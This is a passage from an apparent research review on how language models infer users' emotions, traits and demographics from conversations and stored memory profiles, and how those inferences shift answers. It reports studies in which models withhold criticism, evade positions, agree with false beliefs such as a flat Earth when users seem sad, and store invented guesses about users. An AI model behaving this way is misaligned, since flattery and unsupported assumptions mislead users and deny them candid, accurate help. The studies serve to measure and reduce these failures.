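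These descriptions changed what the models assumed about users. The model trained on the antisocial set attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. One user was reluctant to help their husband negotiate a discount on a car repair after doing a lot for him that year. The original model described the user as seeking emotional balance, while the antisocial model described the user as planning to use the task for "emotional leverage."

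The researchers then used Cheng's method on 300 requests for advice. Both the original model and the antisocial model reported assumptions about whether the user wanted validation. In the original model, the assumption that the user wanted validation had a correlation of 0.31 with a validating reply, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in validation scores. In the antisocial model, the correlation was −0.02, so the assumption did not help predict the reply. That model's replies were more closely related to its assumption that the user was right, with a correlation of 0.35.

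The results also depended on how the researchers asked. When the antisocial model gave scores, it was more inclined than the others to assume that users wanted validation. When it described users in its own words, it mentioned validation or reassurance in 17% of cases, compared with 27% for the original model. Studies that each used only one of these methods could therefore disagree about which model is more likely to assume that users want reassurance.

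### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues attribute the excess reassurance to training on conversations between people. They had GPT-4o write 48 pairs of questions, then checked that the questions were realistic. In each pair, one version hints at a wish for comfort and the other asks for an assessment. For example, "This headache is probably nothing, right?" is paired with a question about which symptoms would be concerning. Some participants said what kind of support the person asking wanted, while others imagined asking an AI system the question and said what kind of support they would expect.

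For the comfort-seeking versions, 94% of answers in the human condition were emotional support or reassurance, compared with 58% in the AI condition. For 50 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' validation-seeking scores averaged more than 0.72 on both sets, which is closer to what people infer about a human conversation.

Part of this difference may come from the wording, because people don't always expect to get what they seek; someone might want comfort but doubt that a machine can provide it. In a further test with better-matched wording, participants judged the same text as either a "message" or a "user message to an AI". They again inferred more interest in information and practical help when they thought it was for an AI. So the direction of the result seems sound, but its size is less certain.

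The 58% figure also means that, in most answers, people still expected comfort from an AI when the question hinted at a wish for it. A model that assumes users expect comfort will often be right, but it will be wrong about the large minority who expect information. It is unknown whether that minority is larger in some groups, and Cheng and colleagues recommend studying how people's identities affect their expectations.

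### Judging a stranger and judging the user

A more direct sign of sycophancy is that a model criticizes someone's conduct when talking about them but not when talking to them. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested seven models for this, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions" in 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, using five different wordings and taking the majority verdict. They then sent each post as a user's own message, with no instruction, and an AI judge recorded whether the reply found any fault with the user.

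In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury towards a conviction. When a model evaluated the juror as the post's narrator, it called the juror's conduct highly unethical and possibly illegal. When the juror was the user, the model replied that disclosing the connection "might have been beneficial." When a note added that the user had been feeling sad, the model called any satisfaction at the outcome understandable.

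The models dropped between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgments when they addressed the user. Chance variation would produce changes in both directions, but the models rarely became harsher. GPT-5, for example, dropped 40.6% of its critical judgments and reversed only 3.5% of its favorable ones.

A model's judgment of a stranger is not necessarily its honest opinion. Claude found fault with the narrator in 94% of the posts and Qwen in 58%, so at least one of them was too harsh or too lenient. A model that is too harsh on strangers might become more accurate when it softens its verdict for the user.

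The two versions also differ in that only the third-party version asks for an evaluation. An instruction to analyze someone's actions naturally produces more criticism, and the AI judge counted even partial or conditional blame. A fairer comparison would have the user ask, "Please comment on my actions in the situation described below." Some of the 27.7% to 46.3% would probably remain, but the experiment can't show how much.

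### Adding a note about the user's feelings

The effect of emotion is easier to interpret because it comes from comparing two replies to the user. In one condition, the model saw only the post. In the others, a system prompt also described the user's recent emotional state, such as sadness, loneliness, anger or happiness. This description resembles a stored memory about the user.

Every model withheld more criticism when it had a note about the user's emotion. Gemini's rate rose by 17 to 25 percentage points depending on the emotion, and at its highest Gemini withheld more than half of the criticisms it had made of the narrator. Across the seven models, loneliness had the largest average effect, at 12.9 points, followed by distress at 10.3. But a note that the user was joyful also raised the rate, by 7.8 points. Most of the effect of loneliness may therefore come from mentioning any emotion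 at all, with only about 5 points specific to loneliness.

Li and colleagues didn't test a neutral note, such as one saying that the user had been gardening. Any personal detail might make a model treat an exchange as a friendly chat and evaluate less. The experiment on distress and identity had such a control, in which users mentioned being a student or a teacher.

The effect also depended on how the model learned of the emotion. Claude changed little when the note was in the system prompt, but when users mentioned their distress in an earlier message, it withheld 16 points more criticism than when no emotion was mentioned. A test that used only stored notes would have shown almost no effect in Claude.

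The researchers also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, where a reply can agree, disagree, do some of both or take no position. When users had negative emotions, models were less likely to endorse an opinion they had partly criticized and more likely to avoid the issue, for example by telling users that their feelings were valid or that there are many perspectives. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy. Adding a note that the user was angry raised GPT-4o's rate of moving from disagreement to no position by 63 points, though it had initially disagreed with fewer than 40 of the opinions.

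Evasion can be harder for a user to notice than flattery, because a sympathetic reply that takes no position could pass for a balanced one. A user who hears "you're right" at least knows the model's position. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic answers weakened people's intentions to behave considerately towards others and made them more dependent on the system, and suggest that people already in distress may be especially susceptible.

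### Sad users and warm models

Moral disputes rarely have a verdict everyone accepts, so it helps to look at questions whose answers can be checked. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-70b, to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a friendlier style without changing the content, then trained each model on the rewritten replies. They tested the models on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

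The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed deference or admiration towards the model. Anger and happiness had no significant effect on the difference. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

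Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rate. The warm models gave shorter replies, but this accounted for little of the difference. They did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on general knowledge. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. So the warm style, not the extra training, probably caused the errors.

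These figures show that a user's sadness reduces accuracy more in a model trained to be warm than in the original, but they don't measure how much it affects an ordinary model. A developer who trains a companion app in a similar way could still make its answers less reliable, especially for sad users. Instructing the original models to be warm, without further training, had smaller and less consistent effects. The researchers also note that messages combining personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice.

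### From assumed distress to unequal feedback

Neither Cheng's experiments nor Li's compared demographic groups. To conclude that adaptation to assumed distress treats groups unequally, one has to add a further argument with two premises:

1. Models assume that members of some groups are more distressed, or need more support, than other people who write the same thing.
2. When a model assumes distress, it gives less candid feedback.

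If both are true, members of those groups will tend to get less candid feedback.

Some evidence suggests that models attribute different emotions to people depending on their group. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) asked models which emotion a person would feel in a situation, varying the person's gender. The models more often attributed sadness and fear to women, and anger and pride to men. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) studied the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5, by changing the gender in captions. Emotion classifiers and GPT-4o also read anger into African American English more often than into General American English.

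This evidence is about people in short descriptions and people who write tweets, not users asking for feedback. A model that predicts sadness for women in a one-line scenario may rely little on gender when a long post provides better evidence.

*Social Priors* suggests one way such assumptions could arise. Even when the invented antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, a model's agreement that users are mostly exploitative rose from 13% to 64%. If articles and reports often describe a group of users as fragile, a model might learn to assume its members are fragile. The study varied the motives of AI users in general, so this remains a guess.

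The premise that assumed distress reduces candor has better support. In Li's experiment, a note about distress led the model to withhold more criticism, and in the experiment on warmth, the increase in errors was larger when users expressed sadness. But in both, the model was told about the emotion and didn't have to infer it. A vague impression based on a name or dialect might have a much weaker effect than an explicit statement. Cheng's steering experiment comes closer to testing an inferred state, but its most consistent effects were on validation and indirectness. A sympathetic or tentative reply can still contain the necessary criticism.

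Even if both premises hold, the groups' disadvantages could partly offset each other. Suppose a model expects women to be sad and men to be angry. Notes about either emotion led models to avoid disagreement, so both groups might get evasive answers, and the gap between them could be small or even favor women.

The likely size of the gap also matters. The rule from the anger example applies here as well: the gap in treatment is the gap in false assumptions multiplied by the strength of the model's reaction. Suppose a model wrongly assumed distress in 30% of women's messages and 20% of men's, and that assumed distress raised the rate of withheld criticism by 10.3 points, the average in Li's experiment. The gap in withheld criticism would be:

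0.10 × 10.3 points ≈ 1 point

If a model reacted as strongly as Gemini did at its most sensitive, the gap would be 2.5 points. As in the anger example, the gap could be larger if the model also reacted differently to the two groups.

Sycophancy may also vary between groups for reasons unrelated to distress. A model might soften its criticism of users in some groups to avoid seeming prejudiced, so a gap between groups would not be enough to confirm the argument. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists users' demographic characteristics among the factors that earlier research had linked to differences in sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes an analysis involving users' gender and politics, but it examined how closely a model's political explanations matched users' views, not whether the model withheld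 criticism.

### An experiment on the whole argument

A suitable experiment would use posts in which readers from different backgrounds agree that the writer was at fault, and factual questions that contain a clear mistake. Each would end with the same request for an opinion. The researcher would vary only the user's identity, either by stating a gender or ethnicity or by including a cue such as a name. For comparison, some versions would include a neutral detail instead, and others would include no detail.

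Two measurements would test the premises separately. In one set of runs, the model would score how distressed the user seems. In another, it would only reply, so that scoring the user's distress couldn't influence the answer. Raters who didn't know the user's identity would record whether each reply named the fault or corrected the mistake, and would rate its warmth separately.

The researcher would also have to change the assumption directly. In an open model, they could use steering to hold the assumed need for emotional support at the same level for every group, and steer in a random direction as a control. If the gap in criticism shrank only when the assumption was equalized, assumed distress would be causing at least part of the gap. If the gap stayed the same, either the model would be treating the groups differently for some other reason or the probe would have missed the relevant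 assumption. Researchers can't steer most commercial models, but they could add "I'm not upset about this" to every version. This might also make the criticism blunter for everyone.

Such an experiment would need far more data than the existing ones. With 200 posts, a gap of 1 percentage point is a difference of two replies. If the model leaves out about a third of criticisms at baseline, reliably detecting a 1-point gap would take roughly 36,000 replies per group when the groups are compared as separate samples. Giving every group the same posts would reduce that number, because differences between posts would no longer obscure the effect of identity.

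## What a system remembers about a user

Unlike a sad-sounding message in a single conversation, a stored profile can affect every later conversation, even when nothing in the profile is relevant to the question. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Personalization Trap* by giving 15 language models a test of emotional understanding with and without a user profile in memory.

### One test and two kinds of profile

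The test, which psychologists developed for people, has 42 short scenarios about how someone would feel, each with one correct answer. Fang and colleagues took 30 user descriptions from a public collection and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. In one pair, both users are historians. One holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university, had private tutors as a child and owns a Georgian townhouse. The other teaches at three community colleges, rents a moldy basement apartment and sells plasma to pay for research materials. The researchers put the user's description in the system prompt, as a product might do with a stored memory.

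Some scenarios might have different answers for people from different backgrounds. The researchers therefore asked human judges whether two people with contrasting profiles, both trying to be correct, would answer each question differently. They dropped the nine questions for which at least 20% of the judgments were "yes," leaving 33. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the models.

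| Model | No profile | Advantaged profile | Disadvantaged profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Two subtractions show where Claude lost accuracy:

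cost of having an advantaged profile = 90.9 − 80.1 = 10.8 points

further cost of a disadvantaged profile = 80.1 − 77.4 = 2.7 points

Claude lost 13.5 points with a disadvantaged user's profile and 10.8 with an advantaged user's. Without a profile, the model can't distinguish the two users, so the entire 2.7-point gap counts as amplification. That measure leaves out the 10.8 points lost with both profiles.

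Llama 3.2 followed the same pattern, losing about 20 points with either profile. In DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, the two profiles differed by about 5 points, while an advantaged profile and no profile differed by about 3. Six of the 15 models did significantly better with advantaged profiles. Qwen2.5 7B did significantly better with disadvantaged ones, and GPT-OSS 20B improved by about 6 points with either.

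With only 33 questions, each is worth 3 points, so Claude's 2.7-point gap amounts to less than one question per profile. The gap can also depend on which questions are included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a gap of 4.8 points in scores that appear to cover all 42 questions, but only 1.3 points on the reduced test. Much of that model's gap therefore came from questions on which the judges thought a person's background might matter. DeepSeek-R1's gap didn't shrink when the researchers removed those questions.

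### Why any profile might lower the score

A profile may lower a model's score simply by distracting it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 69% to 44% when Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before each question, but only to about 67% with a user profile. GPT-OSS 20B's score improved with profiles but fell from 64% to 44% with the unrelated conversations. These conversations were probably much longer than the profiles, so we can't tell from them how much of Claude 3.7's loss came from distraction. A neutral profile of the same length would have been a better control.

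Distraction by the profile doesn't easily explain why disadvantaged users fared worse. Fang and colleagues classified the mistakes in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and found that 93% of its errors with advantaged profiles involved using the profile, compared with 71% with disadvantaged ones. Given the total number of errors in each condition, the model made this kind of mistake no more often with disadvantaged profiles. The extra mistakes were of other kinds, such as focusing on unimportant details of the scenario.

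In three models, including Llama 4 Maverick, accuracy also didn't differ significantly when profiles briefly mentioned a high or low income, a degree or dropping out of high school, or a disability. These tests used only ten basic profiles, so they could have missed small effects. Still, Maverick's 5-point gap may depend on a detailed account of hardship, which a memory built up over months could contain.

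One possible remedy is to store less information. Fang and colleagues gave models only the three sentences from a profile that best matched the question, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap on the longer test only fell from 4.8 points to 4.0. *HabitusMem* (2026) had more success by storing short statements of what a user's history implies. On knowledge questions, a Qwen model did better with no memory than with the full history, which suggests that the history hurt accuracy. With the short statements, accuracy was 13 points higher than with the full history for Qwen and 11 points higher for DeepSeek, but this approach requires the system to infer the statements correctly.

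### Questions about other people's feelings

Fang and colleagues introduce the problem with Sarah, a single mother with two jobs, whose stress an assistant might interpret differently from a wealthy executive's. In their main test, however, the model judges the feelings of third parties, while the profile describes the person asking. Claude's lower score therefore shows that irrelevant facts about a user worsened its judgment of someone else, not that it misread a poor user's emotions.

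That makes the error easier to see, because the user's mold problem can't change how a stranger in a story feels. If Sarah described her own stress, her two jobs might be relevant, and a system that ignored them could judge her feelings less accurately.

A second test, on managing emotions, was closer to a real request for help. The researchers rewrote stories about other people as questions from the user, such as what to do about anxiety before a presentation. Models chose among four reactions that experts had ranked. The researchers tested only a few models this way, and the user profiles combined age, gender, religion and ethnicity, so the test doesn't compare advantaged and disadvantaged users.

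Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse when the user was a woman, with a coefficient of −0.102, or about 10 percentage points if the statistical model predicts whether an answer is right, as the paper describes. With extended reasoning, the coefficient was −0.036. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better for women, and no group of users had consistently worse results across the models. Many of the smaller effects deserve little weight, because the paper makes dozens of comparisons and its 95% confidence intervals are too narrow for its own standard errors. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Claude's result for women, which is more than eight standard errors from zero.

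### Training a model to disregard the profile

Fang and colleagues also tried to remove the effect with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. They attached random user profiles to general questions unrelated to emotions or the user. The preferred answers were correct and not influenced by the profile, and the rejected ones were wrong. Training on about 500 pairs was enough to change two small models.

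| Model | Emotional understanding, with profile (%) | Advantaged minus disadvantaged (points) | General knowledge (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 53.3 | 5.5 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 63.7 | −2.3 | 62.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, before | 59.1 | 1.7 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, after | 60.3 | 0.4 | 66.4 | 58.8 |

The gains on emotional questions are encouraging because the training data contained no such questions, so the models seem to have learned a more general habit. But Gemma came to slightly favor disadvantaged users, and both models became worse at following instructions.

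The evaluation also didn't include questions whose answers should depend on the profile, such as a pregnant user's question about ibuprofen. It is unclear how much benefit larger models would get. The researchers found that models such as GPT-5 could already answer the training questions correctly with an irrelevant profile attached, although those questions weren't about emotions.

### Guesses that stay in memory

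The models received Fang's profiles as facts. A real memory may also contain guesses. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) studied how often models make unsupported claims about a user. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users who each reveal three facts. One user is a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then did six personal tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home.

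An AI judge classified every claim about the user as stated, reasonably inferred, stereotyped or fabricated. The last two categories, which counted as unsupported, made up 27% of claims in the gift task and 58% in the descriptions of homes. The average unsupported share for individual models ranged from 35% to 49%. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported or unsupported.

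These rates partly reflect the tasks. A user who asks a model to imagine their apartment invites it to make things up, and a convincing letter of recommendation needs achievements that a model can't find in three casual facts. When the researchers asked only what could be inferred about the user, the judge marked at most 4.6% of each model's claims as incorrect. About a quarter of the unsupported claims in the personal tasks were stereotypes and the rest were inventions, so the overall rate doesn't measure social bias.

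Users who defied common stereotypes, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights, received fewer unsupported claims (37.0%) than users who fitted them (44.8%). The judge assessed whether a claim had support, not whether it was true, so the first group did not necessarily get more accurate answers. A guess that a nurse enjoys yoga is unsupported for either group, but it is more likely to be true of a user the researchers designed to fit the stereotype.

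Sun and colleagues had the models update a stored profile over eight rounds of messages to study how guesses accumulate. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6's grew from 15.5 to 104.5. Growth was close to linear in nine of the 12 models. GPT-5.4-nano's profiles barely grew because it replaced most of their contents with each update.

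The pilot had only two invented users. Its prompt told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so much of the growth may come from following instructions. Sun and colleagues also found no case in which a model withdrew a guess because of a later message. This is more worrying, since the prompt allowed models to delete contradicted entries. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time for fun.

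Persistence can widen a group gap even if a system never becomes more biased in how it reads each message. Suppose it wrongly infers confusion from 5% of messages in one group and 10% in another, and that these errors are independent. If it judges every message afresh, the gap in false guesses stays at 5 points. If it stores each guess and never deletes it, the chance that a user has at least one false entry after n messages is:

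1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the error rate for one message. After ten messages, the chance of having a false entry is 40% in the first group and 65% in the second, a gap of 25 points, up from 5. After 50 messages, the chances are 92% and 99%, and the gap is down to 7 points because almost everyone has a false entry. These invented figures show that a gap can widen and then narrow while both groups fare worse, so testing after only one number of messages could be misleading.

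### Memory and agreement

The best evidence from real conversation histories concerns sycophancy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 students and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini, with an average of 90 messages per student. They then gave five models ten requests for advice, based on Reddit disputes in which the writer was in the wrong. They counted how often a reply didn't suggest that the writer was at fault in any way.

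They added the full conversation history, a short memory profile distilled from it, or unrelated conversations of the same length as the history. The table gives each model's rate without any context, then the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No context | Unrelated conversations | User's full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
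| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No significant increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

The fifth model, GPT-5.1, didn't change significantly with either kind of user information. For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated conversations had nearly the same effect as the user's own history, so knowledge of the user can't explain much of the increase from full histories. Zewe reports in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that Jain suggests a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

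The much larger effect of memory profiles could come from the profile's concentrated description of the user, the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer, or both. Such instructions can differ greatly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one prompt with a warning not to force unrelated memories into an answer and another with an instruction always to look for connections. A researcher could separate the two causes by giving the model the same profile with and without an instruction to use it.

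Jain and colleagues found no significant link between users' gender or political views and the increase in agreement. This is evidence against a large difference between user groups in these models, but a sample of 38 students could easily miss a modest one. The study compared replies with and without context, and didn't measure whether agreement grew from day to day.

Models' political explanations came closer to a participant's views when the models could infer that participant's politics accurately, so even an accurate guess can make an answer one-sided. Having a conversation history made no significant difference by itself.

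### A user's own biases

Agreeing with a user's prejudices is a separate problem from being prejudiced against the user. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 160 prompts on subjects such as abortion, climate change and physics. In one type of prompt, the user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. For example, a user might deny that gravity makes objects fall to Earth and then ask whether it does.

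The researchers used each belief and its opposite equally often, so the answers of a model unaffected by the user's belief would match it half the time. They report that models systematically adapted their answers to the wording of the prompt, even on factual subjects. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) describes a similar result, in which all 21 models shifted towards the user's political bias.

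Adas and colleagues conclude that models can reinforce users' biases. Their tests don't show that models amplify those biases, because each test was a single exchange and didn't measure whether anyone's belief became more extreme. The result also doesn't show that models treat some groups of users worse than others. A model could agree equally with users of every background who say that gay people shouldn't have equal rights, and the danger would still be mainly to gay people.

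The two problems can overlap when a user's prejudice is about themselves. A woman who has absorbed the stereotype that women are bad at mathematics might tell a system that she is hopeless with numbers. If the system agrees and leaves out the calculation she needs, it both reinforces her bias and gives her a worse answer.

Memory can also let a user's prejudice influence a model's decisions about other people. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models three kinds of memory system and simulated 100 exchanges with a user. Some of the user's ordinary questions included prejudiced stories, such as one blaming a setback on a group's supposed faults. Every 20 exchanges, the researchers had the models make decisions such as estimating the salaries of people who differed only in race or gender.

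Bias in these decisions increased over time and spread to unrelated subjects. But the simulated user kept supplying prejudiced stories, so the increase may reflect the growing number of stories in memory rather than the system building on its own earlier conclusions. Adding a fairness tag to each exchange before storing it cut the accumulation of bias by more than half. A general instruction to be fair had a weaker, shorter-lived effect.

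### How a wrong guess could confirm itself

A system's guess about a user can reinforce itself only if the system's answer changes what the user writes next. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop in *Technological folie à deux* and call it bidirectional belief amplification. A user expresses a belief, perhaps a paranoid one, and an agreeable chatbot endorses it. The user then expresses the belief more strongly, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

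The researchers simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. When the user's rating was one point higher, the chatbot's next rating was 0.45 points higher on average, and a one-point rise in the chatbot's rating predicted a rise of 0.37 in the user's. Following one extra point around the loop gives:

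0.45 × 0.37 ≈ 0.17

The two coefficients show influence in both directions, but they don't show runaway growth. Taken alone, they imply that an extra point of paranoia in one speaker would come back as about a sixth of a point and soon die away. The effect could last longer or grow if each speaker's own paranoia also carried over from one message to the next, which the researchers allowed for separately.

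A similar loop could start with a system's mistaken belief about the user instead of the user's belief about the world. In a hypothetical case, an accountant who is still learning English asks what "escrow" means, and the system stores "has trouble with financial concepts." Later, the accountant asks which of two mortgages will cost less over ten years. The system omits the calculation and recommends the one with the lower monthly payment. With no figures to check, the accountant asks, "So I should take that one?" The system interprets this as a wish for simple advice and stores "prefers not to see financial details." When the accountant next asks about refinancing, it only recommends speaking to an adviser.

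The system wrongly treats each follow-up question as new evidence that the user struggles with finance. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 50% and assumes that people who struggle are twice as likely as others to ask such a question. One follow-up raises the estimate to 67%, and three raise it to 89%. But if a recommendation without figures leads almost everyone to ask the same thing, the question is not evidence about the user, and the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

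Research supports some links in this sequence much better than others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system makes an unsupported claim about a user | Sun and colleagues observed this in all 12 models, though some tasks invited guesses |
| It stores a guess and keeps it despite contrary evidence | Sun and colleagues observed this in a pilot with two invented users |
| Stored information changes a later answer | Fang and colleagues observed this with invented profiles, and Jain and colleagues with profiles from real conversations |
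| The changed answer makes the user write something that seems to confirm the guess | Dohnány and colleagues observed mutual influence between two copies of a model, but on a different kind of belief |
| The system stores that reply as further evidence | None of these studies tested it |
| The whole sequence happens more often in some groups | None of these studies tested it |

A developer could interrupt the sequence at more than one point. Sun and colleagues recommend labeling each stored entry as something the user stated, something the system inferred from identified evidence, or something it generated without evidence. A system could then treat "has trouble with financial concepts" as a guess and check it against the accountant's original words. Preference training could reduce the effect of irrelevant entries on later answers, but the entries would remain in memory. No one has yet tested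 Sun's labels or Fang's training with people who respond to the answers over many conversations.

### Why accumulation is hard to measure

A single-message test can't detect whether bias builds up over a conversation, and longer tests can be misleading. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests for social bias in conversations, Gemma 3 12B showed bias in 3.3% of single-question tests. By the fifth turn of one type of conversation, the cumulative rate was 16.3%. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to produce a biased answer, so the cumulative rate can rise even if the chance of bias on each turn stays the same. With a constant, independent 3.3% chance on each turn, about 15% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one biased answer. If the cumulative rate counts conversations in this way, Gemma's result could occur with little or no growth in bias from turn to turn. Comparing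 the rate on the fifth turn alone with the rate on the first would be a better test for growth.

An earlier message can affect an answer regardless of its content, so *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) compares biased messages with neutral ones. Six of the eight models gave less biased answers after a biased message than after a neutral one, while DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave more biased answers. The study covers errors of reasoning such as the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Comparison with neutral messages would be just as useful in research on stored stereotypes.

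Simulated users also may not correct a system as real users would. In the MirageBench pilot, the models updated their memories without answering the user, so no one could object to a bad answer. In the simulations of paranoia, the same model played both sides of the conversation, and a model trained to be agreeable may accept a premise that a person would reject. In a real conversation, the accountant might write, "I can do the math, just give me the figures," and a responsive system would abandon its guess.

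Simulations could also understate how serious accumulation is. Real users can't correct a stored guess they don't know about, and may respond to poor answers by asking less or leaving. Whether simulations overstate or understate the problem overall probably depends on the product and on how easily users can see what it has stored.

Asking people what they think may not reveal the problem either. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants used a chatbot over several sessions. Those whose chatbot had a memory rated its responses about as appropriate and competent as the control group rated theirs, and reported no more regret about sharing information or about their decisions. Ratings of competence rose over the sessions in every group. Memory may have done little harm in this study, or participants may not have noticed what it changed.

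Jain's use of real histories avoids some problems with invented users, but the students didn't reply to the test answers, so the experiment couldn't measure the next step in the feedback loop. A fuller experiment would randomly assign people from each group to a system with no memory, one that remembers only what users state, or one that also stores its own guesses. If the gap between groups grew only with the system that stores guesses, those guesses would be the likely cause. To test this, the researcher could delete the guesses partway through for half of that system's users and see whether the gap narrowed.

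## Whether models act on what they infer

A stored note that an accountant struggles with finance does no harm unless it changes an answer, and the same is true of anything a model infers during a conversation. A language model processes every word, so a mention of a husband or a night shift will leave a trace in its internal activity even when the user only wants to convert a file. Researchers can often use a linear probe to predict the user's gender or income from that trace, but the model may still give everyone the same instructions for converting the file.

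A probe shows only that the information is present in the model. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes. As in the anger example, even stereotyped inferences create no gap in treatment if the model doesn't react to them.

### A dashboard of the user

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. They also built a dashboard that showed users the model's apparent impression of them and let them change it. Changing an impression altered the model's internal activity and could alter its answers. *What gives you away*, a later forum post, offers the example of a model that infers that a traveler is poor and leaves out the more expensive flights.

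In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues extended the work to several open chatbots. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cue's effect passes through a particular internal signal, and concluded that the inferred traits help determine the chatbots' answers. They call the analysis "delicate" because the cues are subtle and other features of a conversation can produce the same change.

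A dashboard depends on the accuracy of its probes, which can give strange readings. *What gives you away* reports tests on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, using 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature. On a scale from 0 (female) to 1 (male), a neutral question scored 0.94, "My husband and I" scored 0.97, and "As a mum of three" scored about 0.50. Adding one emoji changed the reading from male to female in 15% of the relevant messages. The readings alone can't show whether the fault lies in the probe or in the model's own impression.

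### From a cue to a film recommendation

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) traced demographic cues from the conversation, through the model's activity, to its recommendations. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), including Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B.

For each of 50 scenarios, GPT-4o wrote matched conversations with five user messages. In the cued version, each message contained one hint of a single demographic group, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a playground game. The neutral version kept the same topics but replaced the hints with filler. Neither version named the group, and both ended with the same request for five films. The conversations covered nine groups, three defined by race, two by gender and four by age.

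The researchers measured the difference in meaning between the plot summaries of the two lists of films, and the increase in the share of films that GPT-4o classed as associated with the group. By at least one of these measures, the cues changed the recommendations in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed them in all five models, while cues suggesting a White user changed them in none. Models may therefore answer a user with no racial cues much as they answer a White user, though the study didn't test this explanation.

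The next step was to measure how far the cues changed the model's internal activity:

signal = size of (activity after cues − activity after neutral conversation) ÷ size of activity for the question alone

In symbols, this is:

s = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ ÷ ‖A(question)‖

Here A is the list of numbers describing one layer's activity as the model finishes reading the request. The double bars denote the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the difference has a length of 6 and the question alone has a length of 40, the signal is 0.15. Dividing puts layers on a common scale, because some have much larger activity than others.

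Yan and colleagues averaged the signal over the ten layers that seemed to matter most. To find them, they ran the neutral conversation but replaced one layer's activity with its activity from the cued conversation. They ranked each layer by how much closer this brought the model's next-word prediction to its prediction in the cued conversation.

The table shows how closely the signal tracked the change in recommendations across the 50 conversations for Llama-3-8B.

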